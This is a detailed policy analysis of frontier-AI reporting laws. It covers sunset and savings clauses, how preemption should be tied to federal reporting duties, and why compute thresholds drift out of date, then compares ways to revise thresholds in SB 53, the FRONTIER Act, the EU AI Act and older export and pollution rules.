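Under section 109 of title 1 of the U.S. Code, penalties and liabilities already incurred under a temporary law survive its expiration unless that law provides otherwise. A developer that broke the rules in November 2029 could still have to pay after the law expired on 1 January 2030. But this general provision was not written for reports, and a savings clause would have to cover several other matters.

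The simplest case is a report whose deadline falls after the law expires. Suppose a developer learns on 30 December that someone has stolen its model weights. Under the 72-hour deadline, its report is due on 2 January, a day after the law has expired, so it could argue that it no longer has to file. It could argue the same about a summary covering October to December that is due in mid-January. The savings clause should require reports on everything that happened up to and including the law's last day.

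Confidentiality matters even more, because companies will write less in the law's final year if they think their reports may become public. The FRONTIER Act exempts assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. It does not exempt incident reports or summaries of internal use. It only directs Commerce to limit who can see them, and that directive might end with the law. General exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably protect much of the content, but state attorneys general can also receive these reports, and their copies may fall under state records laws.

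The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 offers a better model. Its information-sharing title expires, but the expiry clause keeps the title's rules in force for anything companies shared beforehand, so a company that sent a warning on the last day keeps its protection. An AI reporting law could use almost the same wording.

A sunset clause must keep record-keeping duties in force after the rest of the law expires. The FRONTIER Act requires developers and assessors to keep each assessment and its supporting material for five years, so an assessment finished on 1 December 2029 must be kept until 1 December 2034. If that duty expired with the rest of the law a month after the assessment was finished, a company could delete the file, and Congress would lose evidence it might want when deciding whether to restore the law. The same risk applies to audit reports, which companies must keep for as long as a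 model is in use plus five years.

The June draft protected employees who reported problems, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act does not. If Congress restores this protection, it should cover anyone who reported a problem while the law was in force, even if the retaliation came later. Otherwise, an engineer who warned Commerce in November and was fired in February would have no claim if the law expired in between. Section 109 might not help her, since the company had not retaliated while the law was in force.

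Assessors would have a similar worry about lawsuits. Under the July bill, a licensed assessor generally cannot be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for deliberate misconduct that causes death or serious injury. An assessor sued in 2031 over a 2029 assessment would want to know whether that protection still applied. If the law left this unclear, assessors might refuse work in its final year or charge much more for it. Critics who think the protection is too generous should argue that before the law passes. Removing it later by accident would expose assessors to lawsuits over work they had agreed to do on different terms.

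Open investigations need staff as well as legal authority. The savings clause should let Commerce and the Attorney General finish existing cases, demand documents in them and ask a court to order a missing report. It should also state what happens to emergency orders already in force. A 90-day order restricting a dangerous model from 1 December would normally last until 1 March. Without a savings clause, the company could argue that the order ended when the law expired on 1 January, even though the model might still be just as dangerous.

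### Linking preemption to the duties

If the federal reporting duties expire but the preemption of state law does not, neither the federal government nor the states can require reports. A developer that wanted no reporting at all would then only have to help block the renewal bill, so it would have no reason to accept audits or better forms in return for renewal.

If preemption expires and the duties continue, developers will have to satisfy both the federal government and several states. That would be annoying and somewhat wasteful, though California's law already lets a company meet its incident-reporting requirement through an equivalent federal one. No government would lose information, and industry would need a new vote to restore preemption.

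The safest link between preemption and the federal reporting duty fits in one sentence: "Section 9 applies only while developers have an enforceable duty to report under sections 4 and 5." The word "enforceable" matters because a court might block the federal duty, or an administration might exempt nearly every company from it, long before any expiry date. If preemption ended only on that date, states would have to wait for years even though nobody was collecting federal reports.

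State duties should then resume after a short notice period, perhaps 60 days, to give companies time to adapt their federal frameworks. If Congress later restored the federal law retroactively, states should keep the reports they received in the meantime. Trahan's November revision would make most of this unnecessary, according to Broadband Breakfast's account of her summary, because more protective state laws would remain in force throughout. But weaker state laws could still matter if the federal duty lapsed, so the revision should still say when they resume.

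### Three complete designs

The simplest design ends the whole law on one date. Duties and preemption expire together, so Congress has to renew both or neither. This design reflects how little anyone knows, and it may be the only version that sceptical legislators will accept. Its main weakness is that a useful duty can lapse without anyone having decided to end it. A longer period before expiry, an automatic extension and a guaranteed vote would remove much of that risk, but the president could still veto a renewal and congressional leaders could still refuse to schedule the vote.

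A second design makes the duty permanent but lets its details expire. The statute would require developers to report on training, safety practices and incidents. Agency rules would supply the forms, technical definitions and testing methods, and would expire about every three years unless the agency reissued them. *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (Federal Register, 2021) took a broadly similar approach to the health department's regulations, but the department withdrew the rule before any of those regulations expired.

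When the FRONTIER Act appeared, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent assessment of AI, gave the main reason for keeping details changeable: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work" (Fathom, 2026). Fathom developed the assessment model in the bill, so it has a stake in the argument, but testing methods do go out of date quickly. Under the bill, an applicant for a licence must explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and Commerce must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete.

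A hostile administration could let the detailed rules expire, leaving companies with a permanent duty to report but no requirements for what their reports must contain. Congress can prevent this by writing a minimum into the statute. The FRONTIER Act lists nine subjects that every safety framework must cover, from risk thresholds to cybersecurity. If the detailed rules expired, developers would still have to cover those nine, and officials would still receive useful information.

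The third design makes the duty permanent but requires a review and a vote every few years. Officials keep receiving reports unless Congress passes a law to stop them. Critics can fairly object that the vote achieves little if the duty continues by default, since members might approve a useless form every five years to avoid the effort of abolishing it. But the review would have to show whether anyone had used the reports, and a recorded public vote would make it harder for members to ignore a finding that nobody had. If they ignored it anyway, fewer than twenty companies would fill in a useless form for a few more years, which is a much smaller loss than accidentally ending useful reports.

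The third design, with technical details that expire as in the second, is therefore the best of these for a duty that only requires companies to provide information. Preemption should have its own expiry date, because preempting state law by mistake deprives states of power they may need. If Congress will accept only a temporary law, the law should last five years rather than three, or its term should start when the first assessor is licensed, so that Congress has some assessments to read before it votes.

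## Why do compute thresholds go out of date?

A compute threshold can go out of date while the reporting duty it triggers stays in force. Frontier developers use more training compute every year, so more models pass a fixed threshold, including some no longer near the frontier. Developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute, so a dangerous ability that once required training compute above the threshold may later appear in a model trained with less. Raising the threshold helps with the first problem but makes the second worse, and lowering it does the opposite.

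### More models pass the line

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent confidence interval fourfold to sixfold), according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. Developers have achieved this growth with more chips, better chips and longer training runs.

If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months. The 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The first model known to have passed 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released it in February 2025, sixteen months after Biden signed the order and one month after Trump revoked it.

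*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. The table gives the median forecast for the end of each year, with the 90 per cent interval in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
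| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast starts with the total computing power that companies will use for AI, which it expects to grow about fourfold a year. It assumes that 30 to 40 per cent of this will go into training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. It repeats the calculation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate and the share that the largest training run will take. When the method was applied to 2020–2023, every actual count fell inside the 90 per cent interval, but this is a fairly weak test because the method had been fitted to data from the same years.

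The latest published count, from Epoch AI, lists 33 models above 10^25 operations. Only two of them, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have a central estimate above 10^26. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but there is too little information to be sure. The list stops in mid-2025. For that date, the midpoint between the forecast's year-end medians is about 34 models above 10^25 and three or four above 10^26. The match is good, but about 30 models had already passed 10^25 when Kumar and Manning published the forecast in April 2025, so the count is not yet a serious test of it.

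A month later, Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one) and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, though both forecasts rely on the same database and share its gaps.

An agency can't use these forecasts directly as a count of the reports it will receive. One company may train several of the models, and it could cover them all in a single quarterly summary but would have to file more often if each release needed its own report. The forecasts also leave out most modified versions. Epoch counts V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one model because R1 was built by training V3 further, whereas California requires a new report when a developer substantially changes a frontier model. A model released only in China would not fall under American or European law, so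 it would add no reports there.

Growth in training compute may slow soon. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic because a developer could wait and use better chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months. Models would then take a few months longer to crowd above a fixed threshold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

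### The same ability for less compute

Improvements in training methods are harder to measure than growth in compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score. They then related the score, C, to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much the score rises with compute, and b covers everything else, mainly better algorithms and data. To find k, they compared Meta's Llama models of different sizes within each generation, since those models shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so after one year a developer could reach the same score with less compute by a factor of

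e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

This estimate depends heavily on which models k is taken from. Using Llama 2 gives a factor of about 4, and using Llama 3.1 gives about 20. Across all three Llama generations, estimates range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed only the models with the most efficient methods at each date, they got a factor of about 9.

They left out models that developers had trained on the answers of larger ones. That makes sense for measuring progress at the frontier, but a regulator needs to know how soon anyone can match an existing model by any method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tried to measure this. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. For each of several capability levels, the author found the least compute that any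 model had needed to reach that level, and tracked how that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The author expected a decline of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* called the method unreliable, partly because its results for single capability levels ranged from about 2 to many thousands. Newer models may also owe some of their scores to training aimed at the tests. When the author removed two models that the critic had blamed for the high result, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, and the critic conceded that point. The two still made similar forecasts, since the critic expected that within a year a developer could match one particular DeepSeek model with about a thirteenth of its compute.

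Older estimates of algorithmic progress are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of roughly threefold or fourfold a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One reason is that much of the older work covered only pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter article, tries to include the later phases. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

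Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could reproduce it three years later with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations (10^26 ÷ 27). If it falls by a factor of six each year, the developer would need about 4.6 × 10^23 operations (10^26 ÷ 216).

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | After three years | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
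|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10× | 10^25 | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 20× | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 months |

At any of these rates, a model could have the same ability while using less compute than the EU's threshold well before a review in the fifth year. Such models would fall below California's threshold almost at once, because the first model was right at that threshold.

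The later figures in the table may be too pessimistic, because they are based on the assumption that small training runs improve as quickly as large ones. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study by MIT's FutureTech research group, found that most efficiency gains depend on scale. Its experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, the compute needed for a given ability will fall more slowly as smaller models attain it. But the study extrapolated its results across about five powers of ten and did not account for better data, which may explain much of the recent progress.

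### What a count of training operations misses

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still much better. Ho and colleagues score it at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a difference of about a year of progress at the frontier. Using their average value of k, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much compute to make that improvement without better methods. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

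Compute thresholds go out of date partly because companies have been using compute for experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes developers testing many training recipes before they commit to a long run. xAI's Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A model's compute total does not normally include the operations used in failed experiments, even though the company may have needed those experiments to develop the model.

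Reinforcement learning after pre-training is a smaller problem for the law, since California already counts the compute used for it. But that figure is hard to check, because developers publish so little about this phase that Epoch AI could not work out how fast the compute used in it was growing.

Distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", creates a more serious gap. Epoch's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. If the same ratio held today, the student of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's total. That would work when one company owns both models, but a company that distils a competitor's model from its public answers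 may not know how much compute the competitor used.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it use more compute to produce each answer, a stage called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found that all start from training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations stays below California's threshold whether it works on a problem for a second or a day, although it may solve much harder problems in a day.

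Training compute also doesn't reflect how many agents a company runs together. These agents are copies of a model that act on their own and divide up a task. A company could run one copy to look for flaws in a piece of software, or a thousand copies that share what they find, and its training total would be the same. Officials could learn about such a system from California's summaries on internal use, but only if the company already counts as a large frontier developer and has assessed the risk.

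### Only developers know the totals

Outsiders can no longer say with much confidence which models are above a threshold. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not disclosed their training compute, and there seem to be no reliable public estimates. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier and trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest run had kept growing at the long-run rate, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by then. Either companies had stopped scaling up single runs, or someone had trained a much larger model without publishing the figure.

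When a developer publishes how large a model and its training data are, anyone can calculate the training compute fairly accurately. Otherwise Epoch AI has to infer it, often from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

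The method does not work at all for reasoning models, which spend extra compute on each answer, because their scores reflect that compute as well as training compute. Epoch therefore lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without estimates of their training compute. It assumes that they are above 10^25 FLOP because of the hardware their developers own and the models those developers probably built on. Most frontier models are now reasoning models.

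A whole company's compute is somewhat easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. But a company's total does not show how much went into any one model.

Officials therefore need the reports that a threshold triggers, because without them they could not tell which models were covered or whether the number needed changing. Reports don't solve the problem completely, because developers calculate their own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU's law nor the 2023 American order included an independent technical way to check those figures or detect whether a company had left out a training run.

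### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI policy researchers, made the best-known defence of compute thresholds in 2024. As Kumar and Manning summarise it, compute is useful as an initial filter to pick out general-purpose models that should then be examined more closely to determine how dangerous they are. Compute is related to a model's ability and risk, and is easier to measure than the other things that go into the model.

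Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued the same year that thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small recent models had already outperformed much larger old ones. A regulator that relied on compute might burden harmless models and overlook dangerous ones.

Events since then have mostly supported Hooker's argument that compute is a poor measure of danger. GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with the view that more compute reliably makes a model more capable. But compute can still be a useful filter even if that view is wrong. Of the more than 3,700 models in Epoch AI's database, the 33 known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP in training are less than 1 per cent, and they include models from most of the companies that a regulator would want to hear from. *Beyond Training*, which is largely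 about what thresholds miss, still accepts them as a useful way to screen models at the training stage.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold is effective only if developers need large, monitored clusters to train advanced models and the models they can train below the threshold are not dangerous. That paper is about restricting AI development, where one missed model could defeat the purpose. A reporting requirement can tolerate more mistakes, since officials who miss one model still learn something from reports on the others.

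The first condition may weaken as developers learn to train one model across many separate sites. Each site could be too small to attract attention even if the whole run was enormous. Under Commerce's proposed 2024 rule, a developer using slow links between sites could have avoided the cluster report. It would still have had to report the training run, but officials would have been less likely to notice if it didn't.

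The second condition depends on whether an ability stays dangerous once many people have it. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, a later model that can do the same with a hundredth of the training compute is just as dangerous, and probably more so, because more people can afford to train one. The danger from cyberattacks may fall over time as defenders use similar models to find and fix the same flaws. A fixed threshold suits dangers that fade as an ability spreads better than those that persist.

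A legislature could keep lowering the threshold to follow the first kind, but it would soon cover too many models to be a useful filter. If the compute needed for an ability fell sixfold a year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. According to Epoch AI, at least 324 models were already above 10^23 in May 2025, and fewer than half of them were notable enough for its main database. A threshold that low would bring in many developers whose models pose no special danger, and the agency would have to find the few worrying reports among hundreds.

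A high threshold can still give officials a warning if a new danger first appears in one of the largest models. They would then have some time before smaller developers could reproduce it, though perhaps less than a year.

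## How should a rule let its compute threshold change?

A legislature that writes a compute threshold into law has to decide who may change it later. It can keep that power for itself and ask for expert advice, or let an agency change the number by regulation. It can also let officials apply the rule to individual models below the threshold, or replace the compute threshold with one based on how much a developer spends.

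| Method | Who decides | Direction | How fast | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the statute with yearly advice (SB 53) | California's Legislature and governor | Up or down | Usually a year or more after the advice | Mainly voters, since legislators need not give reasons |
| Agency regulation (FRONTIER Act) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Public comment, then at least 180 days | Courts, and Congress by resolution |
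| Delegated act (EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 97) | European Commission | Up or down | Three to six months after adoption | The Parliament or the Council can block it; EU courts |
| Designation (EU AI Act, Article 52) | European Commission | Adds single models | No fixed period | EU courts; the developer can ask for a reassessment |
| Spending test (proposed) | The legislature sets the amount | Coverage follows each developer's budget | Every year | Courts, and officials who inspect the accounts |

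### A number only legislators can change

SB 53 leaves the final decision to the Legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex. An earlier version of the bill gave that job to a new Frontier Model Division, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

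Keeping the number in the statute makes the law predictable. A developer planning a training run for next spring can be fairly sure that 10^26 will still be the threshold. The drawback is that legislators may not read the Department of Technology's yearly advice in a busy session.

The department's instructions also tie its recommendations more to the frontier than to danger. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, requires the department to recommend a definition of "frontier model" that fits models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That wording favours a higher threshold if the frontier moves to 10^28 operations, but it gives the department no clear reason to recommend a lower one if someone builds a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25. The Legislature recognised this gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind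 the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Because the department must also follow any compatible federal definition, a federal decision to raise the threshold could lead California to do the same, even if Congress left the state law in place.

The California Department of Technology invited public comments for its first review until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. In early August, the department's tracker, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

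### A number that can only go up

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026, would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to set each at the level "best calculated" to include models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. The bill lists factors to consider, including better algorithms and hardware, changes in the cost of training, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned.

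At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase in the threshold was warranted and publish the decision with its reasons. Any increase would need public notice and comment. It could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule was published, so a rule published on 1 September 2029 could apply from 28 February 2030. The delay would keep some companies reporting for six more months even though they would have no new burden to prepare for, but it would also give Congress time to object.

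Courts might seldom review an increase in the threshold, because the companies it exempted from reporting would have no reason to sue. But a research group that used the published reports could argue that it had lost information the law entitled it to, and courts sometimes accept such claims. Congress could also overturn the new rule by a resolution of disapproval.

The upward-only rule has a respectable purpose, which is to prevent an agency from lowering the threshold to bring more companies under its own authority. This is a common fear about delegated power. A start-up that plans to use 5 × 10^25 operations can tell its investors that only a vote in Congress could bring the model under the law. Raising the threshold is also the right response when too many models exceed it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and most of them may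 be of little interest to officials by then.

But the bill does not allow Commerce to lower the threshold when a dangerous ability comes to need less compute. Suppose the ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^27 operations, and the compute needed for it falls sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. After about 23 months, developers could reproduce it with less than 10^26 operations. If Commerce had raised the threshold to 10^27, then after about seven months they could reproduce it without having to report. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and better algorithms are a strong argument for lowering the threshold.

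The bill's definitions make this worse, because they define catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, a model below the threshold cannot present catastrophic risk however dangerous it is, so the Under Secretary would never find that the threshold was too high. The emergency power to suspend a model uses the same definitions, so it would not cover such a model either. Congress could fix this by defining catastrophic risk, for the purposes of section 3(f), as a risk from any foundation model.

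An increase may also be hard to undo. If Commerce raised the threshold to 10^27 and found a year later that it no longer received reports on the models that mattered, it could try to repeal its regulation and restore the statutory threshold of 10^26. A company could object that this was a decrease and that Congress had authorised only increases. The bill should at least allow Commerce to return to 10^26, since that would cover only those Congress had already agreed to cover.

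### Moving both ways, and adding models by name

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

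The Commission can change that number in either direction by a delegated act, a binding measure that fills in or amends details of an EU law. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so the presumption need not always depend on compute. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. The act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

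The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and dozens of models might soon pass 10^25. Raising the threshold tenfold would have left only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list above it, by Epoch's central estimates.

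Some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption, according to the 2025 article. Article 52 already allows rebuttal in a narrow form. A developer that passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument. A broader right of rebuttal would make a low threshold more workable, because a developer could get a harmless model exempted without a change to the threshold.

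Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy and tools, and how many businesses and people use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can challenge the designation in the EU courts.

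Designation is useful because it depends on what a model can do as well as how much compute was used to train it. Designation also singles out a company, so published criteria matter a great deal. Anthropic had no published criteria to consult when the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June 2026. A fair procedure would normally give the company notice, the evidence and a short time to respond before the designation took effect.

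### Counting money instead of operations

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a test based on the company. Its sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The paper argues that such a test would need changing less often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. Legislators who are not AI experts would also find a budget easier to follow than a change in training methods.

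They raised good questions about how to count compute. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, should the compute used to produce that data count? If a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated part count twice? A model that keeps learning while customers use it might never finish training. If a covered model produces a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, is the new model covered? Two states could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold.

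Spending thresholds raise similar questions. Suppose a company pays $3 billion for a data centre and uses 40 per cent of its capacity for training. If the law counts the training share when the company pays, the total is $1.2 billion and the company is covered. If the law spreads the cost over five years, the training share is $240 million a year and the company may not be covered. The U.S. House of Representatives bill deals with part of this problem by defining AI development spending to include amounts whether a company records them as an immediate expense or spreads them over time. Regulations would still have to say how to divide the cost of a shared data centre.

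A company could also split its research among subsidiaries to evade the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that company, banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. The House bill counts affiliates together to prevent such evasion.

The more serious objection is that a spending test leaves out cheap models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the test may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to developers far behind the frontier, and say they don't have a very good answer for this. A lower threshold, such as $100 million a year, would cover more companies but still miss a developer with a budget of $20 million.

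The spending test works better for large companies because it can cover everything they do. A developer could report regularly on any major new ability in any of its models, whether the model was new or updated. SB 53 is narrower, because its safety frameworks apply only to a company's frontier models and it encourages but does not require incident reports about other models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a compromise in which a developer's whole AI business would come under the law if one of its models exceeded 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in compute. The developer would still need a compute count or a cost estimate for its largest model, but no longer for its smaller ones.

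### Five models under four rules

Suppose five companies each release one model. Model D has the most dangerous ability, perhaps because its developer had unusually good biological data. The table shows which models each rule would cover.

| Model | Training compute | Fixed at 10^26 | Raised to 10^27 | One tenth of the largest run | Fixed at 10^26, plus designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
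| B | 8 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| D | 9 × 10^25 | No | No | No | If officials designate it |
| E | 3 × 10^25 | No | No | No | No |

Raising the threshold to 10^27 would save two companies some paperwork, but officials would then receive reports from only one developer. That would be a poor choice here unless officials already knew that B and C were harmless.

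The relative rule sets the threshold at 3 × 10^26 operations, a tenth of model A's compute. The threshold follows the frontier without a vote or a new regulation, which is useful if legislators expect to neglect updating it. However, whether a company is covered also depends on what its competitors do. If A's developer next trains a model with 1.5 × 10^28 operations, the threshold rises to 1.5 × 10^27 and B is no longer covered, even though B has not changed.

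B's developer might not know the threshold, because the leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use. Officials could announce a number each January from the reports they had received. But anyone could multiply it by ten to learn the size of the largest run, which that run's developer might regard as a trade secret. Rounding the number would make that figure less exact.

Only designation reaches D without also covering E, though lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 would do the same for now. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, another developer could match D a year later with 1.5 × 10^25, and the threshold would have to fall again. Lowering it immediately to the EU's 10^25 would cover that later model, but also E and probably dozens of others.

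Whether a spending test covers D depends on how much D's developer spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test covers a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI, but not a biology start-up with a budget of $80 million.

Officials can designate D only if they find out about it, and its developer doesn't have to report it to them. European officials have some help because the AI Office can request technical documents, which developers of smaller general-purpose models must also keep. American officials would have to rely on voluntary tests, outside researchers, whistleblowers or an accident. They might designate D only after its release, when copies of its weights could already be on thousands of computers.

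Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them. If D's developer published an alarming test result and became subject to the law a week later, the next company might skip the test. Officials can reduce this problem by testing a sample of smaller models themselves. Designation is still the best addition to a fixed threshold, but to make it work, a legislature should fund those tests.

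### What happened to older thresholds

American limits on computer exports show how quickly a technical threshold can become outdated. In the 1990s, the government measured a computer's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1999, special checks on exports to countries such as China and Russia began at 2,000, and Apple advertised a new desktop computer as powerful enough to fall under the controls. In July of that year, President Clinton announced an increase to 6,500. After further increases, President Bush announced a level of 190,000 in January 2002, 95 times the limit two and a half years earlier.

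Congress kept a check on these increases through a 1997 law, which required the president to send it a report justifying each new level and delayed the change for 180 days. That was a long time given how fast computers were improving, and in 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. GAO found that the 2002 report did not adequately justify the increase, but the new level took effect anyway. A waiting period therefore helps only if someone in Congress is willing to act during it.

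For export controls on computers, changing the threshold number eventually wasn't enough. GAO warned in 2000 that foreign buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a powerful system. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the old measure with one better suited to modern processors. An AI law may also need to let regulators change the measure, since training across many sites and heavy use of compute after training both make the present one less informative. The Commission can already add indicators under Article 51, whereas section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary change the numbers but not what they measure.

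The Toxics Release Inventory offers a better way to limit an agency's discretion. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of listed chemicals if they make, process or use more than a set quantity. In the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, Congress generally set this threshold at 25,000 pounds a year for making or processing a chemical and 10,000 for using it in other ways. Section 313(f)(2) lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) change the thresholds, but the reports required under a revised threshold must still cover "a substantial majority of total releases" of the chemical at the facilities subject to the law.

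The agency can therefore raise a threshold to spare small users, as long as the reports still cover most of the pollution. It can also lower one, as it did in 1999, when the EPA cut the threshold to 100 or 10 pounds for several chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. It set the threshold for dioxins at a tenth of a gram, because a small amount of dioxin can do serious harm and a threshold suited to solvents would have been too high. For the same reason, the 2023 executive order set a much lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data.

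An AI law could require any new threshold to cover a substantial majority of the models that show dangerous abilities in independent tests. Suppose models A, B and D show such abilities. The fixed threshold of 10^26 covers two of the three, while 10^27 covers only one, so the increase to 10^27 would fail. A court could check whether a threshold met this requirement more easily than whether it was "best calculated" to capture risk. The requirement would again mean testing models below the threshold, because officials cannot calculate a majority without knowing roughly how many dangerous models the threshold misses.

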